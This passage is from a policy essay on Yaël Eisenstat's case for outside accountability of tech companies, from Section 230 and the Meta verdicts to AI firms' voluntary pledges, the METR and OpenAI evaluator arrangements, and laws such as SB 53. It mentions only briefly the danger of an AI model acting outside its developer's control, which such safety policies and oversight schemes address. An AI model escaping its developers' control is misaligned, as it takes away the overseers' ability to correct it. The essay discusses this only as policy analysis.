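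She wants to reform the law and has never advocated repealing it. In CommonWealth Beacon, she, Megan Iorio and Laura Edelson explain why some immunity is necessary. A company liable for everything its users posted would have to stop moderating, censor heavily or stop hosting users' posts. They call this "the moderator's dilemma". But a company can change its autoplay or the timing of its notifications without reviewing posts, so in their view a lawsuit over those features does not create the dilemma. They had also examined companies' patents, which describe goals such as longer use and more return visits without reference to what users see.

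That essay asked the highest court in Massachusetts to read the existing law narrowly. Eisenstat has also asked Congress to rewrite the law, and in 2024 she and Katie Paul published the essay *Yesterday's Legislation is Failing Us in the Fight Against Tech-Fueled Violence*. The Algorithm Accountability Act, a Senate bill that Techdirt's *Bipartisan Senators Want To Honor Charlie Kirk* criticises, comes close to her distinction. It would remove a company's immunity if the company used an algorithm to amplify content that caused harm.

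Techdirt argues elsewhere that Section 230 is useful because it lets companies get weak cases dismissed early and cheaply, and that any exception for recommended content would destroy this benefit. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that large companies could absorb the extra legal costs but small ones could not. Eisenstat told the panel that lawsuits are one of the ways Americans have chosen to hold corporate power to account. She and her critics therefore agree that more cases would reach the stage where companies must produce evidence, but disagree about whether that is desirable. Her answer does not address small companies, although she accepts that disclosure rules should account for a company's size and could say the same about liability.

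A more serious problem is that narrower immunity would not give anyone a winning case. The audience member who objected to her drug comparison also pointed out that courts have long refused to hold publishers liable for harm that their speech inspires, including suicides that families blamed on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. A voter misled by the false post would still have to show that recommending it broke a law.

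The recommendation might also have constitutional protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided shortly before the panel met, the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms could moderate. Vera Eidelman, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, told the panel that the majority had treated choosing, ordering and prioritising posts as protected expression. Eisenstat agreed that both state laws went too far, but she complained that the industry "wants it both ways". Companies claim the rights of speakers when a state regulates their feeds, then claim immunity for other people's speech when somebody sues them.

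A federal appeals court soon accepted a version of this complaint. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after TikTok recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to her. In August 2024, the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive act (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Section 230 covers only other people's content, so it did not protect the company.

This reasoning helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, but it gives the company a First Amendment defence because the court treated the recommendation as expression. Eisenstat would rather treat such recommendations as conduct, which would avoid that defence, but *Moody* makes this hard to argue for an ordinary news feed. Huddleston (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers algorithms and how far the First Amendment protects them.

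### Meta in court

Cases about harm to children have tested Eisenstat's approach further than any legislation has. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its products negligently and that their defects were a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury also found YouTube liable. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

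In *For Meta, The Mask Is Off*, written about a week later for The Contrarian, Eisenstat welcomed the verdicts because the juries had treated social media as a product whose makers are responsible for its design. She saw financial pressure as the best available tool until Congress acted. She noted that Facebook's share price rose in 2019 when regulators fined it $5 billion over privacy, whereas Meta's fell 8% on March 26, after the two verdicts.

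She had a stake in these cases because two of her colleagues testified in New Mexico and the state's investigators modelled their tests on her team's research. She also overstated the result when she wrote that the trials had proved Meta's knowledge "beyond a doubt", since civil juries apply a lower standard of proof.

Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July 2026, as she had expected, and the appeals are pending. Meta disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

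Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks the design argument is vulnerable on appeal because it could apply to any product that competes for attention, including streaming services and video games. He agrees that the companies did wrong, but would prefer a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. That would still be external accountability, and legislators would define the duty in advance.

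In New Mexico the case moved to a second stage, in which a judge could order changes to the platforms. In August the judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, 2026). He also ordered measures to protect young users. A federal trial brought by four more states began that month in California, with 25 others due to follow (Fortune, 2026). *Meta's Landmark Settlement Is Only the Beginning of Social Media Accountability*, by Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors, describes a proposed settlement under which Meta would accept enforceable safety standards for children. Meta could not drop these standards just by announcing it, as it did with fact-checking, but they would not bind its competitors.

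The largest award has come from a separate New Mexico case about what Meta told the public. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that a jury found the company had wilfully lied 26 times. The lies concerned privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the company's inquiry into app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, during which it had recruited Eisenstat. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

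Cases about deception fit Eisenstat's distinction better than cases about recommendations, because the company itself made the statements and the court does not have to decide which users' posts were acceptable. They can also give a voluntary commitment legal consequences if the company misleads people about keeping it. But a company can reduce that risk by promising less or only in vague terms, which is a good reason to combine such lawsuits with compulsory disclosure.

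### Could a government abuse these powers?

Some critics fear that officials would use oversight of platforms to suppress speech they dislike. Lawfare cites the debate over the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy group, said the bill should be used to keep material about transgender identity from minors, and one of its Senate sponsors, Marsha Blackburn, appeared to suggest something similar. Her legislative director denied that the bill would target any community.

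Eisenstat's main protection against this is to regulate companies' tools rather than content. She also told the panel that there should be limits on "jawboning", in which officials informally press platforms to remove posts. Yet her own account of Facebook partly supports the critics. If the company went easy on Trump because he could regulate it, officials with more discretion over platforms would have more ways to extract favours.

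Her proposals give officials different amounts of discretion. Fixed disclosure rules leave them little room to favour anyone, and in a lawsuit a judge or jury, rather than the government, decides the case against the company. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would be easier to abuse, because a federal agency would choose which research projects to approve, and an administration hostile to studies of disinformation could turn them down. The Act's protection for researchers who collect public data would be harder to abuse, since they would not need the agency's approval.

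## Does her argument hold for AI companies and their voluntary pledges?

Eisenstat has written far less about AI companies than about social media, and most of her writing on AI companies concerns elections. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, or on the safety policies they have adopted since. Her reasoning about incentives may well apply to these commitments and policies, but anyone who applies it is testing her argument, not reporting her view.

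### What she has said about AI

WIRED published her essay *The Real Reason Tech Struggles With Algorithmic Bias* in February 2019, three months after she left Facebook. She argued that technology companies were doing too little about bias in their algorithms and AI systems because the people who built those systems had never learned to notice their own biases. The CIA had trained her to question her assumptions, and she wanted technology workers to have similar training, which companies could provide without any new law.

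By 2023 Eisenstat was asking for laws. In *Breaking Open Tech's Black Box*, her June essay promoting California's AB 587, she suggested two possible requirements for developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. They might have to provide more access to information about their training data and better "explainability", the ability to say why a system reached a particular decision. She predicted that technology companies would not open up in these ways voluntarily and would argue that disclosure was too complicated, expensive or risky.

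That was too sweeping. Four days earlier, her own employer, ADL, had praised OpenAI for choosing to publish a "system card" describing how it had trained and tested GPT-4. But ADL's *Submission for NTIA's AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) also complained that the public knew little about the choices OpenAI made when it used human feedback to adjust the model, and that the company had no deadline for updating the card. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 have since met part of her first request by requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Explainability is harder to legislate, because developers often can't say why a large model gave a particular answer.

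The ADL wanted regular, compulsory audits so that the public could check whether an AI developer had kept its safety commitments. It also raised the possibility of strict liability for extremely hazardous uses of AI, under which a company would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. The submission cites Eisenstat's work and the centre she led, but these are the ADL's positions and may not all be hers.

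Her fullest statement on AI came that November, at a Senate forum on AI and elections. In *Written Statement*, Eisenstat (2023) warned of a "perfect storm" of algorithms that amplify inflammatory posts, cheap tools for making convincing fakes, and depleted safety teams. She gave the example of a fabricated video on X in which Jill Biden appeared to denounce her husband's support for Israel. She wrote that fakes also do indirect damage, because once people know they exist, anyone can dismiss genuine footage as fake.

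She thought AI companies were best placed to build safeguards and should do so, but that voluntary safeguards were "not sufficient in and of themselves". She argued that Congress should make developers publish regular transparency reports. She also wanted it to explore requiring risk assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, before a product reaches consumers. She wrote that companies would not prioritize protecting democracy unless their incentives changed. She was not hostile to AI, and pointed out that her rejected plan at Facebook would have used it to scan political ads.

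Here she applies her argument about social media to AI companies, with little new evidence about how AI developers behave. Most of her examples concern what happens to AI-generated material once it reaches a platform. She addressed the same subject in March 2024, in a talk on democracies and elections at a workshop for university teachers listed in CFR's *Societal Implications of AI* (2024), and again as a guest on the podcast episode *Deepfake Democracy*. In June 2026, Eisenstat and Hendrix observed that much of the public conversation had moved from social media to AI. They thought this shift was premature because politicians and influencers still reach the public through the platforms.

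### The White House commitments

The best-known test of voluntary commitments in AI began on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised to test their systems before release, with outside help, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

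The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) notes that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the text was aimed at models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out products already on sale.

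Others made the objection one might have expected from Eisenstat. EPIC (2023), a US privacy group, said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the promises a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

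Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

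A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and withheld the details, since publishing them could help a thief. A high score shows only that a company published the information the rubric rewarded, not that its tests were good. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than Eisenstat's: two years after the first promises, the public still could not tell whether most companies had kept some of the most important ones. The compulsory audits that the ADL proposed would address this problem, because an auditor can inspect security measures without publishing them.

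Some companies scored much higher on disclosure than others, which is another difficulty for her argument. If commercial incentives decided everything, companies in the same business should behave much alike, so leadership, reputation or the kind of customer a company serves must matter too.

### Outside evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies gave outsiders more access than Facebook ever gave its Oversight Board. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce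 and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. A bank cannot turn its examiners away, and the agency that sends them can order the bank to change its practices. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and its only power is to publish what it finds.

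In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, in a filing for investors, where misleading statements carry legal liability, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models.

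An evaluator can therefore publicly contradict the company it evaluates, as the Oversight Board has also done with Meta. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, and a government inspector might well have kept the same evidence secret. Readers must still trust METR's judgment on the central point, though, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to keep making such judgments. Michael Wagner described Meta's election research as "independence by permission", and the phrase also fits this arrangement.

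OpenAI's treatment of its own staff gives a less favourable picture. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

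The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may fairly protect some secrets even from a trusted evaluator, and a researcher with good intentions can still break a reasonable rule. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Eisenstat's objection to self-governance largely applies here, because outside evaluators learn much from employees, and employees who fear for their jobs will say less.

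In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign nondisparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. The case paralleled Eisenstat's own experience, and she had attacked such agreements at Facebook three years before. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice within days, without a court or legislature forcing it to, so publicity can sometimes change a company's conduct quickly when it depends on scarce staff who care about its reputation.

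### Can pledges lead to law?

Defenders of the White House commitments accept that a promise is weaker than a law, but think it can help lead to one. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argue that governments and companies can create and refine such commitments much faster than legislation, which matters when the technology changes quickly.

Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* adds a legal argument. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and once a company has publicly promised to test its systems and report their limits, the commission has a specific promise to hold it to. The article concludes that the commitments may be the strongest step available, given how often party politics blocks legislation in the United States.

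The New Mexico verdict about Meta's false statements supports this argument. But someone has to bring the case and prove that the company broke its promise, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. The argument also depends on a regulator willing to act, and a president can change the commission's priorities.

California offers better support for the claim that pledges shape law. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy describing which dangerous capabilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. Other developers followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 a group of them promised governments that they would publish such policies. In 2025, California's SB 53 made this practice a legal duty for the largest developers. Legislators had working examples to draw on, and companies that already published these policies could hardly call the duty impossible.

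OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the White House commitments but opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Eisenstat would probably recognise this pattern of companies favouring safety in general but resisting a particular law. Anthropic, which also signed the commitments, endorsed the milder SB 53. That counts against treating the whole industry the same way, though a company also has commercial reasons to support rules that it already follows and its rivals may not.

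Paolo Carozza and Suzanne Nossel, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, draw almost the opposite lesson from social media. They favour independent oversight bodies for AI companies, whereas Eisenstat saw their board as a way for Facebook to deflect responsibility. They have direct experience of what such a body can achieve, but also an interest in its reputation. A similar board would suit some disputes over AI reasonably well, such as whether a company was right to close a user's account or refuse a type of request. It would be much less suited to the release of a dangerous model, because a board that hears appeals acts only after the event. An oversight body for AI would need access to unreleased systems, power to delay a release, and funding the company could not cut off. A company might grant all of this voluntarily, but it could also withdraw it unless a law or an irrevocable contract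 prevented it from doing so.

### How AI companies differ from platforms

Eisenstat's argument from incentives begins with advertising, but AI companies earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers. A bank that buys a chatbot wants it to be accurate and predictable, which gives the developer a commercial reason to make it that way. This incentive does not protect people who aren't customers. Someone who pays for a voice-cloning tool may be satisfied with it, while the person whose voice it copies pays nothing and has no influence over the seller. The difference in revenue is also narrowing, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Competition gives AI developers a separate reason to shorten testing, because a company that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to one that doesn't.

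One part of Eisenstat's argument is easier to make about chatbots than about platforms. She has trouble separating a platform's conduct from its users' speech, but a chatbot's developer cannot attribute the output to another author in the same way. The ADL noted in its submission that lawmakers had already said Section 230 would not protect systems like ChatGPT, and that similar views had come up when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*.

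The First Amendment might still protect a chatbot's answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court will rule on the question in this case.

The harms from platforms and AI companies overlap only partly. Eisenstat's proposals fit fake videos and false voting information well, since these are familiar platform problems. AI companies' safety policies are mostly about rarer and more extreme dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or acts outside its developer's control. Lawsuits are a poor protection against these dangers because a court can award damages only after the harm, and the losses could exceed what the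 company can pay, so checks before release matter more. The risk assessments required in Eisenstat's Senate statement were a step toward such checks, and the ADL cited the licensing of nuclear materials as one model.

Outsiders can study some AI risks more easily than a news feed, because anyone with an account can question a public chatbot, whereas a platform shows each user something different. But outsiders can't question a model that a company uses only internally, and METR needed confidential data to judge how fast Anthropic's research was moving. On that subject, the public depends on the company for information even more than Facebook's users did.

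AI companies also face binding rules that did not exist when Eisenstat worked at Facebook. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, but the Act's duties still apply to the company.

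The American rules require less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The political future of both laws is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome.

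SB 53 also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern to one cannot count on the law's protection.

The law's treatment of voluntary commitments is more novel. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise binding. But the company still writes the framework, and it may weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a similar law had covered Meta's content rules in January 2025, Zuckerberg could still have relaxed them as long as he explained why in writing.
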